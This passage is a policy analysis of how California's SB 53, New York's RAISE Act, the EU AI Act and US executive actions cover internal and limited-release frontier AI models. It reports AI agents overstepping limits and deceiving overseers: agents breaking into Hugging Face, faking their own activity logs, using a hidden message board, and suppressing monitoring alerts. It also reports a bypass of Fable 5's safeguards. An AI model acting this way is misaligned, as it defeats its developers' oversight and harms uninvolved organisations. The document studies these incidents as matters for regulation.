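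| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The most useful duty in the two state laws for the period before release may be the requirement that large developers publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it manages the risk that a model gets around oversight. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind used to be voluntary, but breaking one can now bring a fine. The laws don't make the companies' promises any stricter, though. A company that promises little can easily comply, and it can weaken a promise as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

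The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of $500 million, the lowest revenue a large developer can have, while the EU's maximum fine is at least 3% of turnover. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, but neither state set a penalty for failing to do so.

### "Deploy" and "internal use"

In both states, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, unless the third party receives it mainly to develop or evaluate it. So a developer does not deploy a model by letting its staff use it or by giving access to an outside tester such as METR. Anthropic did not deploy Mythos Preview when its staff received it on 24 February, but it almost certainly did on 7 April, because the selected partners were to use the model for their own defensive security work. California requires developers to publish a report on a new model by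 the day they deploy it, and Anthropic published the system card on 7 April. Anthropic would never have to publish such a report for Model 2, which it planned not to release.

Before deployment, the state laws rely mainly on the confidential summaries of risk from "internal use", but neither law defines that term or "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that the threshold for "extensively" could depend on how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how deeply they connect it to other systems, or how far they rely on its answers. A company can therefore pick whichever measure suits it.

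A developer must send California a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law sets no minimum content for the assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of reporting duty rewards companies that assess less. California limits the problem by requiring the developer's framework to cover internal-use risk, so a developer that skipped the assessments it promised there would be in breach.

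### What counts as an incident

Both state laws centre on "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The definition covers only certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The risk can come from storing a model as well as from using it.

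Developers have to report a "critical safety incident", which can take any of these forms:

- Theft or tampering: someone gains access to the weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- Catastrophe: a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
- Loss of control: the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- Deception: a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

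California's theft rule is weak. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of an unreleased model, the company would not have to report the theft to the state until somebody was hurt or a catastrophe followed. Earlier notice might let a government warn likely targets. The EU's Code is better because it treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach and gives signatories five days to report it.

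### When the EU's rules reach an internal model

A company "places a model on the market" when it first makes the model available in the EU. "Putting into service" applies to an AI system, meaning a model together with the software that makes it usable, and includes supplying the system for the company's own use in the EU. Kwon and Casper connect the two terms through Recital 97, an explanatory passage at the front of the AI Act. Under that recital, when a provider builds its own model into a system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.

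Staff usually work with a model connected to code, tools and servers, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most internal models in operational use. They expect the exemption for scientific research to be narrow, covering systems built solely for science but not those that speed up the development of commercial models.

That conclusion is probably too confident. Recital 97 also excludes a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could hardly claim this exclusion for a model that writes the code of a product it sells, but it would have a better claim for one that only runs research experiments, which is a large part of what staff do with new models. A model used only in San Francisco might also fall outside the rules, since "own use" has to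 take place in the EU.

### Was a report due in July 2026?

California's was the only one of the two state laws in force on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the 11 July break-in. The break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI had to report it only if it counted as deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI assessed the break-in against each element of that definition. They thought the agents had arguably subverted OpenAI's controls. They also thought the test was not "designed to elicit" this behaviour, because it measured hacking in a closed environment and the task did not include attacking a real company. They were unsure about deception, because nobody had yet said publicly whether the agents tried to hide their actions. They found increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to establish, because the actual harm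 was so limited.

California did not think a report was due. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the accident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their detailed findings. Mission Local reports that METR found agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes it much easier to argue that there was deception.

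The remaining dispute is whether the incident showed an increased catastrophic risk. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems by themselves from start to finish. The break-in is at least some evidence of increased risk, because the law lists both cyberattacks without human oversight and escape from a developer's control as dangerous conduct. But it was still far from an event that causes $1 billion in damage. Lawyers could reasonably defend either answer, but a careful company would have filed a report anyway.

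| Regime | Was a report due? | Last day, counting from 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Arguable; a state official said no | 4 August |
| RAISE Act, if it had been in force | Equally arguable, and only for a model with a link to New York | 23 July |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part | 25 July |

California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. If OpenAI learned of the faked logs only from METR's report of 26 August, it could argue that the period ended on 10 September. That argument would be harder to make under New York's law. Its codified section on incidents, the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), allows the 72 hours to start once a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

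Europe's rules might not have covered the research model, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, was also involved. The Code gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know that their model was involved. The Commission's power to impose fines began eight days after that deadline.

OpenAI's public admission on 21 July came before all three deadlines, so none of them would have brought the news out sooner. The report itself might have added little, because OpenAI's announcement covered most of what California's form requires: the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. None of the three regimes requires the developer to tell the victim, and not doing so was OpenAI's worst failing in the Australian case.

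A wider definition of a reportable incident would have made more difference than a shorter deadline would have. On 27 June, responders at OpenAI traced an alert to agents that were using a hidden message board. If the law had required developers to report agents escaping their limits, even without harm, the report would have been due on 30 June under New York's deadline, 11 days before the break-in. Under California's deadline, it would have been due on 12 July, one day after it.

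### Have the three gaps closed?

Kwon and Casper examined these laws as they stood in January 2026 and found three gaps: the laws are unclear about which internal systems they cover, they assess systems at fixed points although the systems keep changing, and they leave regulators dependent on what companies tell them.

New York's rewrite kept the word "extensively" without defining it, so it is still unclear when internal use counts as extensive. The new office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could define the term after January. SB 53 gives California's agencies no such general power. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law by 1 January 2027, but its review covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Changing those would not settle what "extensively" means.

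Kwon and Casper illustrate the problem of changing systems with an example. A company assesses a model in January, then spends February training it further and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be far more capable, but if the company considers each change too small to matter, it doesn't have to report anything until the next quarterly summary. A quarter lasts about 91 days, more than twice the 42 days between the first staff use of Mythos Preview and its announcement, so a model could go from first staff use to announcement between two summaries.

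The EU's Code handles this better in principle, because it calls for a new review when a model's capabilities change materially, such as through access to additional tools. But the provider still decides what is material. The guide by Maheshwari and colleagues would help most here because it ties new reports to changes in the models rather than to the calendar, but following it is voluntary.

Regulators still know little beyond what companies tell them. Kwon and Casper compare this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, where companies submit their plans before testing starts. New York's registration will at least show regulators which companies to ask, though not which models they are running. Kwon and Casper don't discuss Article 52 of the EU AI Act, which requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's crossing the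 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice can come long before release, but it does not show what staff use the model for.

Officials in California, New York and the EU mostly lack the detail they would need to check a company's claims. The two states receive summaries rather than the underlying test data. For a model that stays internal, the EU's AI Office mainly gets the company's general framework, because the Code requires the detailed report when a model is placed on the market.

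By November 2026, the people advising California thought the state had more to do. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. It says the state still needs to strengthen independent evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

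### What California has received and enforced

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where developers can file incident reports and internal-use summaries, and the public can report incidents. Outsiders can't see how many filings it has received, because the law exempts the filings from public records requests. Official incident figures, anonymised and combined, should start appearing on 1 January 2027. Anthropic may or may not have reported Model 2 to the state months before it told the public. Legislators seem to know little more than the public. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

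The public parts of the law are easier to police. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. The group could make that accusation because OpenAI's commitment was public, but no outsider could do the same for a missing quarterly summary.

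Attorneys general have mostly used older powers. Fifteen states jointly demanded information from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* wrongly said that OpenAI had released the research model, which suggests how poorly informed officials can be about internal models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

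The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 may still matter in the case, because an unfair competition claim can be based on a breach of another statute. Citing the other laws makes sense if the state thinks OpenAI owed it no incident report. The state argues that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and endangered the public, and neither argument depends on the meaning of "critical safety incident". However, the penalties are lower. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to equal the maximum fine for one breach of SB 53.

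The investigation has already revealed incidents that the reporting system did not make public. Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27. The attorney general also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. But according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had worked constructively with the attorney general's office and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has found.

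Boone also mentions a disclosure that may be a better test of SB 53 than the July accident was. In early October OpenAI reported that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. If agents did this by deception during ordinary work, the exception for tests would not apply, and the only remaining question would be whether the behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Any report OpenAI made to the state about this would be confidential.

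### Protection for whistleblowers

When regulators can't see inside a company, an employee may be their best source. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting concerns, or using contracts to silence them, when the employees have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. The list does not include the press or the Office of Emergency Services, which receives other reports under the law.

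The special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds faked logs while fixing a server might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach of SB 53, but that may not help someone worried about a danger the law doesn't forbid.

The protection is fairly strong for those it covers. If an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order temporary relief, which stays in force during an appeal. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who reports a concern monthly updates. Directors and officers see the reports at least quarterly,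 except any whom the reporting employee has accused.

New York dropped whistleblower provisions and a third-party audit requirement from the RAISE Act during negotiations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

### Burden and trade secrets

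Companies object that reports take staff away from safety work and hand valuable secrets to people who may leak them. xAI made the argument about secrets in a lawsuit against a different California law, which requires AI companies to publish information about their training data. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that such data are valuable because they are not public, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

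The argument is much weaker when applied to SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Both laws keep incident reports and internal-use summaries out of public records and let a developer redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes. The developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An agency could still leak what it receives, and a leak would do more damage if agencies started asking for the details they now lack. For example, the insider-threat indicators that Maheshwari and colleagues reserve for regulators would be useful to a spy.

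A quarterly summary of work that the company already does should not take long to write. Arnold and Llerena suggest several ways to limit the work if the law starts to require more. Companies could file periodic reports for most events, or send a simple notice during an emergency and the full account afterwards. They could also combine and anonymise reports, so that a company that looks hard for problems doesn't suffer for finding them. Not all companies oppose stronger rules. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

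A better objection is that a small state office would be overwhelmed if each of the tens of thousands of cases Mills described produced a report, and could easily miss the few that mattered. Arnold and Llerena would select for events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields like biology or hacking, or expose a security failure. They also want states to pass information on to whoever can use it, often the federal government. New York's office may share internal-use summaries with other agencies, but SB 53's rule on sharing mentions only incident and whistleblower reports.

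### Federal bills and attempts to override the states

Mission Local noted after the July accident that the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. Sponsors had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, the day California's governor signed SB 53. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights, far more than any state can demand. But such a law could fail to reach internal models. The bill defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, and its main sanction is a ban on deploying without complying, so a company that never released a model would have little to fear. Kwon and Casper add that officials can only demand materials from developers they already know about, and a purely internal system gives them no reason to ask.

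Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter bill, told Mission Local that he wants a federal AI safety institute to regulate reinforcement learning. Such regulation would apply to models during training, long before deployment. The federal approach so far is lighter. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported in October that companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from President Trump, while the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly investigating several developers.

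Others in Washington have tried to stop states from regulating AI. Congress rejected a first proposal to ban such regulation. When a similar proposal surfaced for the annual defence bill in November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to oppose it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress passed the bill without it. The next attempt was a Federal Communications Commission inquiry into overriding state AI laws. California opposed the inquiry too, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*.

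SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also lets California accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. New York copied this provision but would still require a copy of each report. In California, a developer could report to the federal government alone, and the state would then know only what federal officials chose to share.

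## Government testing before release

The state and European laws mostly give officials written information about a model. In the United States, officials who want to run an unreleased model themselves usually need the company's consent. President Trump set out the current arrangement on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

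### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

Much of the order concerns the defence of government computers. Section 3 deals with new AI models, and it gave several departments 60 days, until 1 August, to create a test and a framework. The classified test measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying and code-breaking, decides whether a model qualifies, but must first consult White House and cybersecurity officials.

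The framework is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no rule in the order. A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the trusted partners that receive it early. Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models.

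The test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen, or that deceives its developers, is not covered unless it is also good at cyberattacks. The order also doesn't define "access", so a company could apparently offer only the version it plans to sell, with its safeguards on. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that the order provides no new money and warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

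The 30-day period was a compromise. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump called off a signing event in May because he disliked the earlier text. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

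### Why the order sets no date for internal models

The order's 30-day window for government access ends on the day the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". If the order had applied to Mythos Preview, which went to partners on 7 April, the government could have expected access from 8 March at the earliest, when Anthropic's staff had already been using the model for 12 days. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered a single day would still be within the order's terms.

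The order counts back from a model's planned release, so it sets no date for testing a model that the company means to keep internal. Anthropic could use Model 2 for years without reaching a date when the order calls for government access. It could still ask the NSA whether Model 2 is covered, since the order mentions models "under development", but a yes would not set a deadline. The order also would not have set a date for examining the OpenAI research model behind the Hugging Face break-in, even though the test measures hacking ability.

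The Congressional Research Service lists other ways a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models: developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the problems. Outsiders can publicly ask a company whether it put a model through the scheme, but only if they know the model exists.

### The ban on foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls rather than the order to stop the use of two frontier models. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent it a letter barring all foreign nationals from both models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The ban applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said this left it no choice but to switch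 the models off for everybody. Its older models stayed available, and the controls on the new ones lasted until 30 June.

The government gave its reasons through unnamed officials, mainly in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The officials said Amazon and five other companies had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that gave access to its full hacking ability. They said Anthropic had dismissed their first warnings. They also said they had told the company beforehand that this release would be the first test case for the executive order.

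Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. It said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. It named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one model with similar abilities and no such controls. Anthropic argued that if the government treated every company this way, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A source close to the company denied that it had refused to fix anything, and said that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked it to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

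The dispute depends on how much the bypass allowed users to do. Anthropic's reply is incomplete, because a demonstration on minor flaws doesn't prove that the technique would fail on serious ones. But its comparison with other models is a strong point if accurate, because the ban would then have taken very little away from hackers. The government could have settled much of this by describing the technique once Anthropic had blocked it. The charge that Anthropic fell short of expectations is harder to accept, since the framework meant to set those expectations was not due for another seven weeks.

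The government didn't publish the letter either, so lawyers had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely one. Under that act, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has done so fairly regularly for computer chips bound for particular customers in China. Before this letter, it had never used the power against every non-American in the world for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

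The ban also restricted use inside the company, which the executive order cannot do. It was a crude tool for that purpose because it sorted Anthropic's staff by citizenship, and American employees could have gone on giving the models access to the same code and servers as before.

Many people suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the ban. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose", and the Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the ban was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus was less sympathetic, saying that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect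 a government to believe it. Officials also had a specific technical complaint, so a grudge may not be the whole explanation, but outsiders can't tell how much it mattered because the letter hasn't been published.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while the ban on Anthropic's models was still in force. It had planned to release the model to everyone that day, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August article by Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the think tank Center for American Progress, quotes the statements by OpenAI, Altman and Axios.

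Clearance took only about 12 days, but the executive order does not describe this kind of wait. Under the order, the government asks for time before a model goes to trusted partners. Trusted partners already had GPT-5.6, and the government asked for a delay before its public release. The order sets no length or standard for that delay. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by 18 July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

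It is unclear what officials did in those 12 days. On the day of the clearance, OpenAI's agents, some of them running on GPT-5.6 Sol, began the activity that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A government test of the model's hacking skill would have been too narrow to show whether OpenAI's own test environment could contain the model.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official said the voluntary framework was ready by its August deadline (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*; Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House then invited OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic to discuss it. Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026) reported that the measures used in the test and what companies would have to report remained undisclosed.

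The White House framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has been allowed to see it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Several senators had written to the administration for answers.

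As a result, if a developer announces that it shared a model with the government before release, readers can't tell whether the NSA ran the classified test, whether the model crossed the threshold, or what followed if it did. The order provides for nondisclosure requirements, which may forbid the developer to explain. These requirements are meant to protect the developer's secrets, but they could also keep the public from learning that a test was poor.

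Since September, the federal government has added promises and demands that don't depend on a release date. On 29 September, the White House unveiled another executive order and an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the approach as working with the companies instead of regulating them. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, is in charge of the next steps.

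The task force's first case involved an Anthropic model in testing. In October, the company told the State Department that the model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, 19 of them in August. None of the applications went any further. The task force responded that every AI company had a national security obligation to report incidents to the government and fix them. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, adds that the task force named no penalty for companies that fail to comply.

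An obligation with no stated penalty is weak on paper. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. One of its leaders is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and hacks. The task force has until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology. Even without a stated penalty, a company would be unwise to assume, after what happened to Anthropic in June, that it could ignore a demand without consequences.

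In the latest agreement, reached at a meeting in early December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to hire outside auditors, form internal teams to monitor model safety and announce a plan for technical controls, all by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for the controls should follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have independent board committees review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. But unlike the June order, these dates apply even if a company keeps its model internal. Whether the auditors will look at internal models depends on what the companies hire them to do.

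### CAISI and the British institute

The federal government had arranged to test AI models before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, which gave it access to major new models before and after public release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to match the administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American developer was now taking part.

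Within a month, CAISI seemed to have lost influence. The executive order doesn't mention it and gives the Commerce Department only a right to be consulted, through the head of its standards institute. According to BGR, the May draft had left the department out of the consultation. Reuters reported that details of the May agreements had disappeared from the department's website.

CAISI may still be testing models. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear who would do the technical work under the order, and CAISI's staff are obvious candidates. But the NSA director, not CAISI, now decides which models count as dangerous enough for special treatment. The change may matter less to the public than it seems, because CAISI's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for publishing test results either.

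The public has learned more from Britain's AI Security Institute, which disclosed Mythos 5's unauthorised actions during a test. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back from UK* (Koopman, 2026), published in City AM on 25 September, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Politico had reported the request a day earlier, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House.

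A senior official said Washington wanted to make sure American models were secure before companies shared them with allies, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". Anthropic had not given the institute Mythos 5.1, which it was offering only to US organisations at first. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this but said his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either the policy had exceptions or the Americans had finished checking Astra before the institute received it.

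A government has some reason to fix its own systems before telling anyone else how to attack them. That reason is weaker when the other party is a close ally's testing institute, which looks for the same weaknesses and could help find them sooner. A second government's testers are also one of the few checks on the first government's testers. For example, they have no stake in a feud between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

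On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again give the institute early access. The reversal rests on that newspaper's reporting alone, because neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded to a request for comment, according to a Reuters account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

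### The dispute over "de facto licensing"

By the autumn the government had several ways to get at a new model, and they differ a good deal in force.

| | Executive Order 14409 | CAISI agreements | Export controls of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the company refuse? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before planned release to partners | Before and after public release | Three days after release |
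| Effect on a model kept internal | No date for access | Written around public release | Can bar foreign staff |
| What the public can read | The order, but not the framework | Little; details of the May agreements were taken down | Nothing official |

Conner argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who may have it early and when the public may have it, though Congress never voted for any of this. He worries most about abuse. A president could secretly give one party's national committee early access to the best models before an election, or hold up one company's model while clearing one from a rival his family had invested in. Conner has no evidence that either has happened, but he argues that nobody outside would find out if it did.

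He also calls the June ban a stark contradiction of the order's promise not to create a licensing requirement. Legally, it probably isn't a contradiction, because the promise covers only what Section 3 of the order authorises, and the Commerce Department seems to have relied on a separate act that already provides for licences. This is little reassurance to companies, because the government could still lawfully cut off all of a company's foreign users a week after the company had lawfully declined to show it a model.

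Two cases can't show whether companies now feel obliged to ask permission. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the ban on Anthropic's models, and Conner is surely right that OpenAI took note of the ban. But OpenAI also had a Pentagon contract and other reasons to stay on good terms with the government. A company refusing a request and releasing its model anyway would be much better evidence, but OpenAI complied and Anthropic denies having refused anything.

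The best argument for the government's approach is its speed. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable 5's launch, and if the bypass had been as serious as officials believed, a procedure with hearings and published findings might have taken too long. The Congressional Research Service also thinks that examining a model before its public release could reveal vulnerabilities and ways to abuse it.

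There is also a case for secrecy. Developers could train their models on a published hacking test, which would make its results unreliable. A published list of what a new model can break into would help attackers until someone fixed the flaws. These are good reasons to classify the test and its detailed results, but they don't justify hiding the framework, because attackers gain nothing from learning how long a review takes or how a company can contest the outcome.

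The two sides disagree less than the phrase "de facto licensing" suggests. Anthropic objected to the ban but said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set by statute. Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He and Anthropic both want someone to be able to check the government's decision, which at present only people inside the government can do.

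The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a narrower criticism, arguing that the order lets the NSA director both set the threshold and decide which models cross it, so that no one with technical expertise outside the process can catch a mistake. (The order's wording is ambiguous and could give the director only one of these decisions, but no published rule gives the other to anybody else.) A mistake could delay developers by weeks needlessly if the threshold is too low, or let a dangerous model go to partners without government review if it is too high. The public would have no way to notice that a threshold was too high.

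The federation proposes that research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute act as outside assessors. They have secure buildings, experience with both AI and cybersecurity, and no income from the developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants published criteria for choosing trusted partners. Outside assessment would take extra time, but the federation considers this manageable because the centres already hold Defense Department contracts.

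Those contracts are also the plan's weak point. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the assessors would depend on income from the department whose work they were checking. They could probably still catch a badly designed test, but they seem less likely to tell the Pentagon that it had treated a company unfairly.

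## Limited release to selected partners

For a limited release, a company has to choose its partners, decide what they may use the model for and which safeguards to remove, and keep enough records to catch misuse. It must also decide what partners may tell other people, and what would lead it to widen or withdraw access. These choices affect one another. For example, a bank that receives a model without filters needs closer vetting and better logs than one that receives the filtered version.

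### Project Glasswing

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, the partner programme for Mythos Preview, because it judged that AI could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It wanted defenders to use that ability before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, lists 11 outside partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; Apple; the network equipment maker Cisco; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access.

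Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced it. The limited release therefore probably began in March, before the public knew about the model, and Anthropic's staff were its only users for less than the 42 days between their first use and the announcement.

Anthropic expected partners to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and to stage attacks on their own networks. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It promised a public report within 90 days. Wider access to models of this strength would depend on safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. Anthropic did not explain in the announcement how it would log partners' use or what would lead it to end a partner's access.

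Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose them by how much damage an attack on their code could do, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each first had to meet security requirements, which Anthropic did not list. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company also declined to name the new members. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had received access.

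### What the partners found and fixed

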